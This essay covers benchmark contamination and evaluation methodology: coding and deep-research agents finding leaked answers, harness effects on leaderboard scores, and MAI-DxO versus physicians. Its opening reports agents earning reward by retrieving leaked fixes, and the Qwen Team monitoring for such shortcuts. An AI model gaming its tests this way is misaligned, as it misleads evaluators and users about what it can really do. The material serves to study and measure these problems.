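Developers train coding agents on tasks built like those in SWE-bench and reward them for passing the tests, so an agent can earn the reward by retrieving a leaked fix. This differs from self-distillation, where the teacher sees the solution, because the student finds the answer and is rewarded for using it. Agents may keep looking for answers where none can be found. Gui attributes this to training environments that leaked answers.

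In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) tried to remove this incentive when training Alibaba's Qwen models. It filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and monitored training runs for retrieved fixes and other shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

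These figures imply that the total fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone comparing only the totals would have thought the model had got worse, although it solved about 50% more tasks by legitimate means. The team changed both the tasks and the monitoring, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

### Answers found by searching the web

Blocking network access is a reasonable remedy for a coding test, because an agent can fix most bugs offline. But it would make no sense for a *deep research agent*, a language model that answers questions by searching the web and reading what it finds. Such an agent may come across the test question with its answer attached, since people copy benchmark questions to forums, study sites and data collections.

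Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined this with six question sets, mostly from medical exams. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could follow step by step. They distinguished pages that only came from a site likely to hold benchmark material, pages that contained the question's wording, and pages that contained both question and answer. A language model judged whether the answer was present, and human checks on two of the sets confirmed at least 94.85% of the cases it flagged.

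On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it read such a page, counting a missing answer as wrong, and 79% of the time at the next step. Pages on suspicious sites didn't consistently help when they lacked the answer, so counting visits to those sites would be a poor way to measure inflation.

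Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can raise a score by up to 4%. That figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions where its searches turned up no suspicious sites. This comparison seems weak, because the questions in the second group may have been harder than the rest. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and got all three right. Excluding those three questions, its score would have been 23.3%, a difference of 1.5 points.

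Google's Gemini Deep Research shows even more clearly than the coding agents that a model can find published answers without needing them. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. An auditor who saw only the visited pages might have dismissed more than half the score, even though the model missed only three questions without search. On harder questions, searching in the same way could have inflated its score far more.

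Restricting the search to trustworthy sources does not necessarily prevent leakage. The agent Valyu, which appeared to search mainly curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, encountered none of the MedQA answers. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search. Evaluators could then keep the test questions out of the collection, but they would no longer be testing the agents on the open web, where people will use them.

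## How to measure and report skill when information differs

Blocking a coding agent's web access shows how much it depends on published fixes. Other tests of the same agent measure slightly different things, and their results can differ widely.

### Removing a channel or training without it

The quickest test is to remove the information from a finished agent and run it again, as Jain did with the fixes. The drop in score measures how much the agent relies on the information, which matters to anyone who will use the agent where the information is missing. But to learn how good an agent could become if it never had the information, engineers have to train a new one without it.

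An invented example shows why the results can disagree. A robot crosses every dry floor but only 20% of wet ones with its fast gait, and 80% of either kind with its careful gait. Half the floors are wet. If the robot receives each floor's friction value, it uses the fast gait on dry floors and the careful gait on wet ones, and crosses 90% of all floors.

When engineers take the friction reading away, the robot's network still needs a number in its place. The result depends on which number they choose:

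| Robot | Floors crossed | Apparent value of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 90% | |
| Reading fixed at "dry" | 60% | 30 points |
| Reading fixed at "wet" | 80% | 10 points |
| Reading from a randomly chosen floor | 70% | 20 points |
| New robot trained without the reading | 86% | 4 points |

The new robot has learned to identify the surface by pressing on the floor with one foot before choosing a gait, and it is right nine times in ten. The original robot never needed to learn this because it had the friction reading. Losing the reading therefore lowers the original robot's score by 10 to 30 points, but a company deciding whether to fit a friction sensor to its next model should expect the sensor to add only 4 points. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues' walking robot likewise did worse after losing its estimate of the hidden factors than a policy trained without one.

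Retraining can also give the lower score. An agent may learn skills with the help of extra information and keep them after losing it, while a new agent trained without it may never acquire them. Lee and colleagues' student network did not even learn to balance without a teacher. A bad result from retraining may therefore mean the training was too short or used the wrong method. Retraining is also expensive, and independent testers cannot retrain a commercial language model from scratch, so they usually have to rely on other methods.

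### Irrelevant content, equal access and new tasks

Removing an input changes its length and format as well as its content. A long reference text might lead a language model to reason for longer, whatever the text is about. Testers can check this by substituting irrelevant text of the same kind and length, much as Zhang, Chow and colleagues gave some teachers the answer to another problem. If the score stays the same, the content contributed little, but if it falls, the agent may have lacked the right information or relied on the wrong information. In the robot example, the robot scores 70% with random readings and 80% with a fixed "wet" reading, because it acts on the random readings, which are often false.

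Another option is to give the information to every system in the comparison. This removes an unfair advantage from the ranking, but all the scores may still overestimate performance in deployment, and some systems may use the information better than others. Testers can also equalise access by taking information away, as DeepMind did when it limited AlphaStar to a camera view of the game.

New tasks are the best check on what a model remembers. For the 2025 version of their diagnosis benchmark, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of their 304 published cases until they had finished designing their system, MAI-DxO. Most of these cases came out after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older ones.

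That is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, though new tasks may differ in difficulty. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. If the recent cases were easier, that could hide a small drop in scores from not having memorised them. The doctors attempted only the recent cases, so their scores can't show whether those cases were easier. A model trained in 2026 could also have learned from the cases published in 2024 and 2025.

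### Whether a score belongs to the model or the harness

Burnell and colleagues favour scoring a language model and its harness together, because people will use both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept this for deployment. But they argue that evaluators comparing models should disclose the harness and either use the same one for every model or test each model in several.

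On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The top six models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of each other. A company could therefore gain more by reporting a score from a better harness than by moving from the bottom of that group to the top.

The researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no means of recovering from errors. The improved one selected relevant context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the work at every step and could return to an earlier state. The average success rates were:

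| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

To count ranking reversals, the researchers took two models and two harnesses at a time and checked whether the better model changed. It did in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three harnesses. Each pair of models either keeps the same order under all three harnesses or switches order under one of them, which counts as two reversals because that harness differs from both of the others. All three pairs switched order under one harness.

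The reversals are weak evidence. Three of the six depend on a gap of 0.5 points, or one success in 200 runs. If Kimi K2.6 had succeeded two fewer times in the improved harness, there would have been four reversals instead of six. Chance could plausibly explain the larger gaps too, since the test had only 100 tasks.

The experiment gives better evidence that the harness affects the score. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised every model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But that ratio depends on the researchers' choice to test models with similar leaderboard scores and include a deliberately basic harness. Adding a much weaker model would have lowered the ratio, and the researchers do not claim it applies elsewhere.

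### Larger comparisons of models and harnesses

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gives stronger evidence of reversals. The study combined four models with four general-purpose harnesses on six benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Flash could not process images, so two of the benchmarks used only the other three models. Every combination attempted each task four times with the same tool permissions and resource limits. Each harness kept its own instructions, context management and rules for recovering from errors.

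On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, the average success rates were:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

Kimi K2.7 came second in OpenCode, with 88 successes in 180 runs, and last in Codex CLI, with 19 in 180. That difference is far too large to be chance. Counted as in the earlier experiment, the order changed in 9 of 36 comparisons, excluding ties. This is a smaller share than the earlier six of nine, but several of the reversals involve large gaps.

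MiniMax M3 beat Kimi and Qwen in all four harnesses, and DeepSeek beat Qwen in all four. These consistent results are the best evidence of differences between the models themselves, at least for this kind of programming task. A leaderboard that used only Codex CLI would have ranked Qwen above Kimi, although Kimi did better in the other three harnesses.

A harness that suits a model on one task may not suit it on another. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with very long inputs, Codex CLI was the best harness for all four models. Kimi scored 54.0% with it, and MiniMax scored 87.0%, compared with 12.7% in Pi CLI. But for the three models tested on all six benchmarks, OpenCode was the best overall choice. It stayed first when the researchers left out any single model or benchmark.

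The researchers also recorded how often a run ended normally with a result that could be graded. On ClawMark, a test of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi scored 12.0 out of 100 in Codex CLI even though every run finished properly, so crashes cannot explain the low score. In DeepAgents it scored 58.7, although only 53% of its runs finished properly. In some runs, Kimi's reasoning included a planned action that it then failed to take. Those runs scored within 1.3 points of the others in the same harness, so the missed actions don't explain the low score in Codex CLI either.

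Harness differences can also be small on average. In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six models to compare six harnesses, including their own. Their harness, EvoX, succeeded on 56.2% of 691 combinations of task and model, compared with 55.9% for Pi. That is a lead of about two combinations, and the researchers had an interest in the result. The differences for individual models were larger. With GLM-5.3, EvoX beat the average of the other harnesses by 10.7 points. Claude Code did best with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, each a model from the harness's own company.

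One possible reason is that companies train their models in their own harnesses. If so, moving a model to a standard harness is like taking away the friction reading from a robot that has learned to rely on it. A standard harness would test every model under the same conditions, but it could understate how well a model works for users in its usual harness.

The combined score of a model and its harness is the right one for a buyer who will use them together. A claim that one model is better than another needs results from more than one harness, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose testing at least two models with each of two harnesses. They also suggest a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, context, memory, retry rules, checks and permissions. This disclosure takes little effort and helps in both cases.

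Measuring how much of a score comes from extra information requires changing only what the model sees and keeping the rest of the harness the same. Disclosing the harness is not enough, because a harness can also help in other ways. In one experiment, for example, the full harness added checks and recovery steps, which help a model without giving it any new facts about the task.

### MAI-DxO and the doctors

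Microsoft's MAI-DxO is also a harness, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks for errors.

In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly on its own and 81.9% with the standard version of MAI-DxO. The gain was not statistically significant, but the average cost of diagnosis fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Combining several MAI-DxO panels raised accuracy to 85.5%. Weaker models benefited more from MAI-DxO, and the average gain across models from different companies was 11 points. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) ("Microsoft launches AI medical diagnosis system") reports that the 2026 study also attributed much of the improvement to better underlying models. The lead over doctors therefore comes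 largely from the models, while MAI-DxO adds some accuracy and can greatly reduce costs.

The doctors' scores changed more between the two studies than the system's did:

| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, complex cases | Up to 85.5% | 83% |
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Doctors with references | Not tested | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | Not tested | MAI-DxO 80%, doctors 47% |

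*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced an AI success rate more than four times that of experienced physicians. The comparable claim in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) was "more than twice as accurate". Most of the drop came from letting the doctors use references, since the system would still have been nearly four times as accurate as the 2026 doctors if they had worked without them.

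The references account for slightly less than the full 16-point rise from 19.9% to 36%, since doctors without them also scored about two points higher in 2026. The underlying models also changed. The 2025 results for MAI-DxO came mainly from o3, while IT之家 reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best in 2026.

The preprint gives the system's score on all 304 cases but the doctors' score on only the 56 recent ones. Microsoft has also reorganised the benchmark. Nori, Daswani and colleagues report on the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, that published results now use the validation and test cases and leave out a separate training set. The drop in the system's score from 85.5% to 83% therefore doesn't show that the system became worse.

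The emergency cases provide another check on memorisation. They come from hospital records, which models are less likely to have seen than a journal's teaching cases because access requires training and a data agreement. The system still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, so memorised journal cases are unlikely to explain most of its success.

Conditions other than access to references could also have affected the doctors. In 2025, Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors had no time limit and averaged 36 cases each, at 11.8 minutes per case. A doctor with one difficult patient might spend longer. The best doctor was right 41% of the time, about twice the average. The researchers ask whether a system that combines many specialties should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

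### How a case file differs from a patient

Physicians wrote the rules for the Gatekeeper, the language model that answered questions using the case file. It refused vague requests and did not interpret results. If one finding would settle the diagnosis, it withheld that finding until someone ordered the exact test.

A real patient is less reliable than a simulated one. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this directly, the simulated patient admitted it, and the system reached the correct diagnosis for $795, while o3 alone reached a wrong one for $3,431. Asking was a good decision, but a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitizer, and a doctor would then have needed other evidence.

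Because the Gatekeeper had the diagnosis, the results it invented for tests missing from the file may also fit that diagnosis too well. Real tests produce false alarms and unrelated abnormalities. The physicians who checked its replies for leaks could have missed a slight bias toward the diagnosis spread across many replies.

Other simplifications affect both sides. Tests involve no pain or waiting, the patient's condition does not worsen in the meantime, and some of the information is cleaner than it would be in a clinic. Doctors also lose information because they cannot see or examine the patient and must communicate by text. This probably puts them at a greater disadvantage than a language model, which normally works from text.

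### A short reporting form

A reader can judge these differences more easily if the developer lists the available information separately for training, the test, the human comparison group and deployment. For MAI-DxO on the complex cases, the form would look like this:

| Setting | Information available |
|---|---|
| Training | The underlying models' training data, which may include some published cases. In 2025, Microsoft also used 248 older cases to design the harness, without retraining the models. |
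| Test | A short summary, followed by findings on request from a Gatekeeper with the full file. The system did not receive the diagnosis. |
| Human comparison group | In 2025, the same summary and Gatekeeper, but no references. In 2026, separate scores without references (22%) and with textbooks and online sources (36%). No specialist teams. |
| Deployment | Patients' own accounts, medical records and real test results, with delays and errors. Doctors may also examine the patient and consult colleagues. |

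The comparison between the test and the human group matters most for a claim that the system beats doctors. A claim that it will work in a hospital requires a test that resembles deployment, and the form shows large differences between the two. Microsoft's study at a Boston hospital should provide more relevant evidence, because patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. EconoTimes describes the study as planned and says Microsoft gave no start date, although Park reported that it had already begun.
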